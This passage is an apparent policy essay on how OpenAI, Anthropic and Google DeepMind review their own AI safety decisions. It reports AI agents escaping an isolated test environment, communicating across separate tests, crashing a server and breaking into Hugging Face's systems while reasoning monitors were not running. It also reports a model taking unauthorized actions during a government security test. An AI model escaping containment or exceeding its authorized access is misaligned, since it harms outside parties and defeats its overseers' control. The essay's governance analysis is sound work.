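On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wasn't releasing anything at the time, so a veto over releases did not apply. But the SSC also oversees safety during development, and the incident tested whether it could do that. The table follows the chronology in Not For Private Gain's review.

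| Date in 2026 | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed agents from separate tests communicating with one another but did not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". |
| 4–7 July | Agents crashed an internal server. Staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. |
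| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack. OpenAI had not yet realized that its own agents were behind it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. |

The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May and June. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger or was too timid. If nobody told it, it could not use its authority in the weeks when doing so might have helped. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its monitors, which read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests, so the company had less to report to the committee than it should have had.

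Deferring to the people closest to the problem might not have helped either, because they thought the tests could continue. OpenAI kept the tests running until someone made the case for stopping them, whereas on a flight deck doubt is enough to stop the operation. A committee of directors that meets occasionally can't make up for the lack of such a practice, but it could have insisted on a rule that such tests stop whenever agents get out of their assigned environment.

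OpenAI put the SSC in charge of overseeing the investigation. The company also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the pause and the delay as a response to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. These are real sacrifices, but OpenAI made them after a public embarrassment, and no public evidence shows that the committee ordered them.

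### Four part-time directors

When the restructuring went through, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to work on its charitable grants, and still had no chief executive in September.

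Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation does AI research and "ensures safety". OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would hear regularly from the company's safety and security teams. This makes some sense, because those teams know the models far better than newly hired staff at the nonprofit would. But the teams work for the managers whose decisions the committee is supposed to check.

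Accounts differ on whether those teams have also been shrinking or moving. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts it as the fourth safety team the company has dissolved in about two years.

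The nonprofit could probably fix the staffing problem itself. The memorandum requires the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff of its own, the most likely explanation is that the board hasn't insisted on it.

The board's membership may explain why. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. They include D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who were three of the SSC's four members at the time of the restructuring. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. The directors have a duty to put the mission first, and those on both boards must take annual training on that duty. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential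 for profits". Boards normally choose who sits on their committees, so directors who lack Kolter's independence from the corporation may be able to remove him from the SSC.

OpenAI's most substantial response has been to appoint Paul Christiano, the safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September. Christiano has no vote on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. The memorandum required a second director who served only the nonprofit, and *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline. That seems ungenerous, because OpenAI had added two finance executives to both boards in July and could have met the requirement with a third. With Kolter and Christiano, the nonprofit's board has two people who can read a safety evaluation and see what is missing from it, though they hold only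 two of the eleven votes.

Outside testers could reduce the committee's dependence on managers. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four independent organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If they brief the committee directly, it will get information from people who don't work for Altman.

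### Before the share offering

The corporation promised to publish a progress report on its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in early September, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has published one since. The coalition wanted the report to cover the SSC's role before the Hugging Face attack, the committee's resources, and when it had delayed models. Answers to those questions would resolve much of the uncertainty about the committee.

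OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. In May it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. In California, OpenAI faces penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of this newer framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that it is narrower, applying mostly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders and omitting the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. California therefore cannot use this framework to enforce the experts' formal role.

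OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's special class of stock should protect its right to appoint directors because, with certain exceptions, the corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to create other stock that can vote on directors. The SSC's approval right rests on the unpublished contract, and critics want OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive the offering. The nonprofit could agree to weaken either protection after notifying California's attorney general, whose office is already investigating the Hugging Face incident. Most of the nonprofit directors who would have to refuse such a change also sit on the board of the corporation selling the shares.

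## Review within management: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's councils

A reviewer inside an AI company has an advantage over an outside committee because she works alongside the people who test the models and can hear about a problem on the day they find it. But she also works for the chief executive. Her authority depends partly on whether the company needs her approval or only asks for her advice. It also matters who holds the right to approve releases, because giving it to someone who already runs the company, rather than to a safety expert, mostly confirms the authority that person had.

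### What the Responsible Scaling Officer decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) six duties:

- propose changes to the policy
- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check that major contracts are consistent with the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
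- receive and deal with reports of possible violations
- interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear

On paper this is a powerful job, because the second duty is a right to approve and the fourth extends to budgets. The veto held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not cover budgets.

The policy's main procedure covers the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists assess the dangers and draft the report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval they need only when the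 case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

Two executives therefore make the decision, using the specialists' knowledge. A specialist who objects can expect the directors and trustees to see the objection, which is a real safeguard, but normally only after the decision. The reports also don't accompany each new model. A model released between reports needs the RSO's approval and, if it is significantly more capable than its predecessors, a separate published analysis.

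The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. It seems to require both to approve, which would give the RSO a veto. But the policy gives the RSO no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so a chief executive might get around the veto by replacing the RSO.

Staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy, and they can choose a recipient other than the RSO. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Reporting helps less when management has followed every step but its specialists think it reached the wrong answer, because misjudging a risk doesn't violate the policy.

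### A job for co-founders

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer at the time, was Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, then took over and appears to still hold the post.

This arrangement has some merit, because Kaplan understands the models at least as well as anyone who might try to mislead him about them. He is also one of the seven founders who together control most of the general vote, which makes him much harder to sideline than a hired compliance officer. If the chief executive wanted to release a model and Kaplan refused, Kaplan would probably keep his position.

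But a chief science officer is also responsible for making the models better, and a founder has a great deal of money in the company. The Columbia investigators objected to a shuttle programme that set its own safety margins, and an RSO who helps lead the research is in a similar position. The joint decision also adds little if the two people making it think alike. Kaplan and Amodei both signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In Aghion and Tirole's terms their congruence is high, which is reassuring if they are right about the risks but makes the second signature a weak check on any mistake they share. No public record shows an RSO refusing a model that the chief executive wanted to train or release.

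The office therefore mostly confirms authority that the founders already had. It would shift authority away from them if Anthropic appointed a senior safety researcher with no responsibility for the company's products and let only the board dismiss that person.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now separates a modest set of measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry.

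The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the two executives whom the old commitment constrained most were the ones who could propose dropping it. The trustees had no veto, and the directors they had elected were not yet a majority of the board.

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

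Events that same month suggest the second argument was more than an excuse. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. A defender can say that the old rule had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement, though Anthropic also dropped it just as it was about to matter, as a sceptic would predict.

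Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They point out that the old promise always had an escape clause, which the second version broadened to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already thought a real pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead.

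Their worries are serious, though. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have committed to minimum safety spending or required board approval for its most capable models, neither of which depends on competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the harsher complaint that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

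The honesty argument is a good reason to drop a promise the company didn't mean to keep, but a weaker one for leaving so much of the replacement to the discretion of two executives. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay a model capable of dramatically accelerating research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the danger and it hasn't yet matched them. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. A safety expert who wants a pause in those other cases must therefore persuade the executives, whereas before she could at least have pointed to a rule.

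### Who says that a threshold has been crossed

Applying the policy depends heavily on judgement, as its threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if two years' normal AI progress happens in one for reasons that likely relate to automation. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each tripled in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, the second test would require roughly an 81-fold gain in one year.

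No direct measurement can show whether the company has crossed this threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate level. This is a defensible definition of runaway improvement, but the executives who judge whether the company has met the threshold can also propose changing it.

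Outside experts may have had some influence here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR may have influenced that decision, but the timing could be a coincidence. Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold, and it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

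### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

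This is a weaker counterexample to the sceptic's argument than it first appears. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Pausing general releases could cost more, since Anthropic pays its enormous computing bills by selling access to its models.

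Some people doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that the company was also moving researchers to safety work and that an insider would probably expose a fake pause, but I find neither reply decisive.

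The second is better, because a false public statement would now cause problems with shareholders as well as staff.

It is also unclear whose judgement prevailed, since Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" on a higher standard. The policy doesn't seem to have required the delay, because by Amodei's account no American company has a long lead. Outsiders would have seen the same announcement if the safety staff had asked for six months and got six weeks, or if the idea had been his from the start. A chief executive who chooses caution for his own reasons may make the company safer without deferring to anyone.

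An earlier episode looks a little more like deference. In the summer Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to product work, so the timing depended on evidence of better security rather than a set date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

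### Staff who doubt their own models

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a wider disagreement inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

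The report doesn't show that managers overruled their experts. The models were unreleased, and "many employees" may include engineers and salespeople as well as safety researchers. Anthropic's pause on general releases suggests that the doubters were getting their way on that point. They had less success with internal use and with training, which Anthropic delayed but did not abandon. Keeping a model inside the company removes only some of the danger, because it can still write the company's code and help build its successor.

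The number of people who talked to a journalist also matters. They may have wanted the public to know, or they may have found Anthropic's formal channels too limited, as these are designed for reporting violations and commenting on risk reports. The company used to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has promised to show them only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited security, which is a reasonable concern for a growing company with valuable secrets, but fewer of the people who might object can now see all the evidence.

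### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, although its founders tried to get one. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. All the groups that review Google DeepMind's models are therefore part of the corporate hierarchy that produces them.

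| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Studies extreme risks from very capable AI and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company |

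The AGI Safety Council has the clearest expertise of the four. Shane Legg, a co-founder who has worked on the subject for decades, led it when Google DeepMind described it in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). But the council makes recommendations, while approval comes from the Launch Review forum. The AGI Futures Council helps some of Alphabet's directors understand the issues, though directors and senior managers already had authority over the company.

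The AGI Safety Council may still have real authority if the launch forum's members are busy and usually follow its recommendations. They might not follow them when a major product is ready and a competitor has just released a better one. No public record shows the forum, or any of the three councils, blocking a launch. They may have obtained changes or delays in private. The chair of OpenAI's committee has testified under oath about two delays, but nothing similar exists for Google DeepMind.

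In September 2026 Google transferred about 90 people who worked on responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs department, which handles legal and policy matters. The move understandably worried some staff. Reviewers who sit with researchers learn about problems early and informally, and the global affairs department may focus more on what could embarrass the company than on what could go wrong in a model.

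There are reasonable arguments for moving Google's reviewers to a central team. Staff who no longer report to the laboratory's managers may find it easier to criticize its work, and a single team can apply the same standards across Google's products. NASA made a similar separation after the Columbia accident, but it also gave the independent engineers power over waivers. Moving Google's reviewers would have a similar effect only if their new department could stop a launch and made that decision on technical grounds; otherwise they would be further from the models and have no more authority over them.

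### Risk officers in banks

Banks have employed senior managers to restrain their colleagues for much longer than AI companies have. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher on their index if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

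Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. Part of this link may arise because cautious banks both appoint strong risk officers and take fewer risks, which is hard to rule out completely. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who works for the company can make a difference if the company gives the job enough rank.

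A co-founder would score very well on rank. But a bank normally keeps its chief risk officer separate from the people who make the loans and trades, whereas Anthropic's RSO has also been one of the leaders of its research. A bank also scores higher on the index if its risk committee has relevant experience, which means experience in finance. The equivalent for Anthropic would be a director with a background in AI safety, but its safety and risk committee doesn't have one.

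The AI reviewer's job is harder than a bank risk officer's in three ways. A risk officer can draw on records of thousands of past loans and on daily market prices, while an AI company may be judging a danger that has never occurred. Regulators can punish a bank for ignoring its risk officer, but Anthropic's policy is largely voluntary. And a bank's shareholders are among those who benefit when its risk officer prevents a bad loan, whereas a Responsible Scaling Officer who blocks a dangerous model may be asking shareholders to give up a profit mainly to protect people who have no stake in the company.
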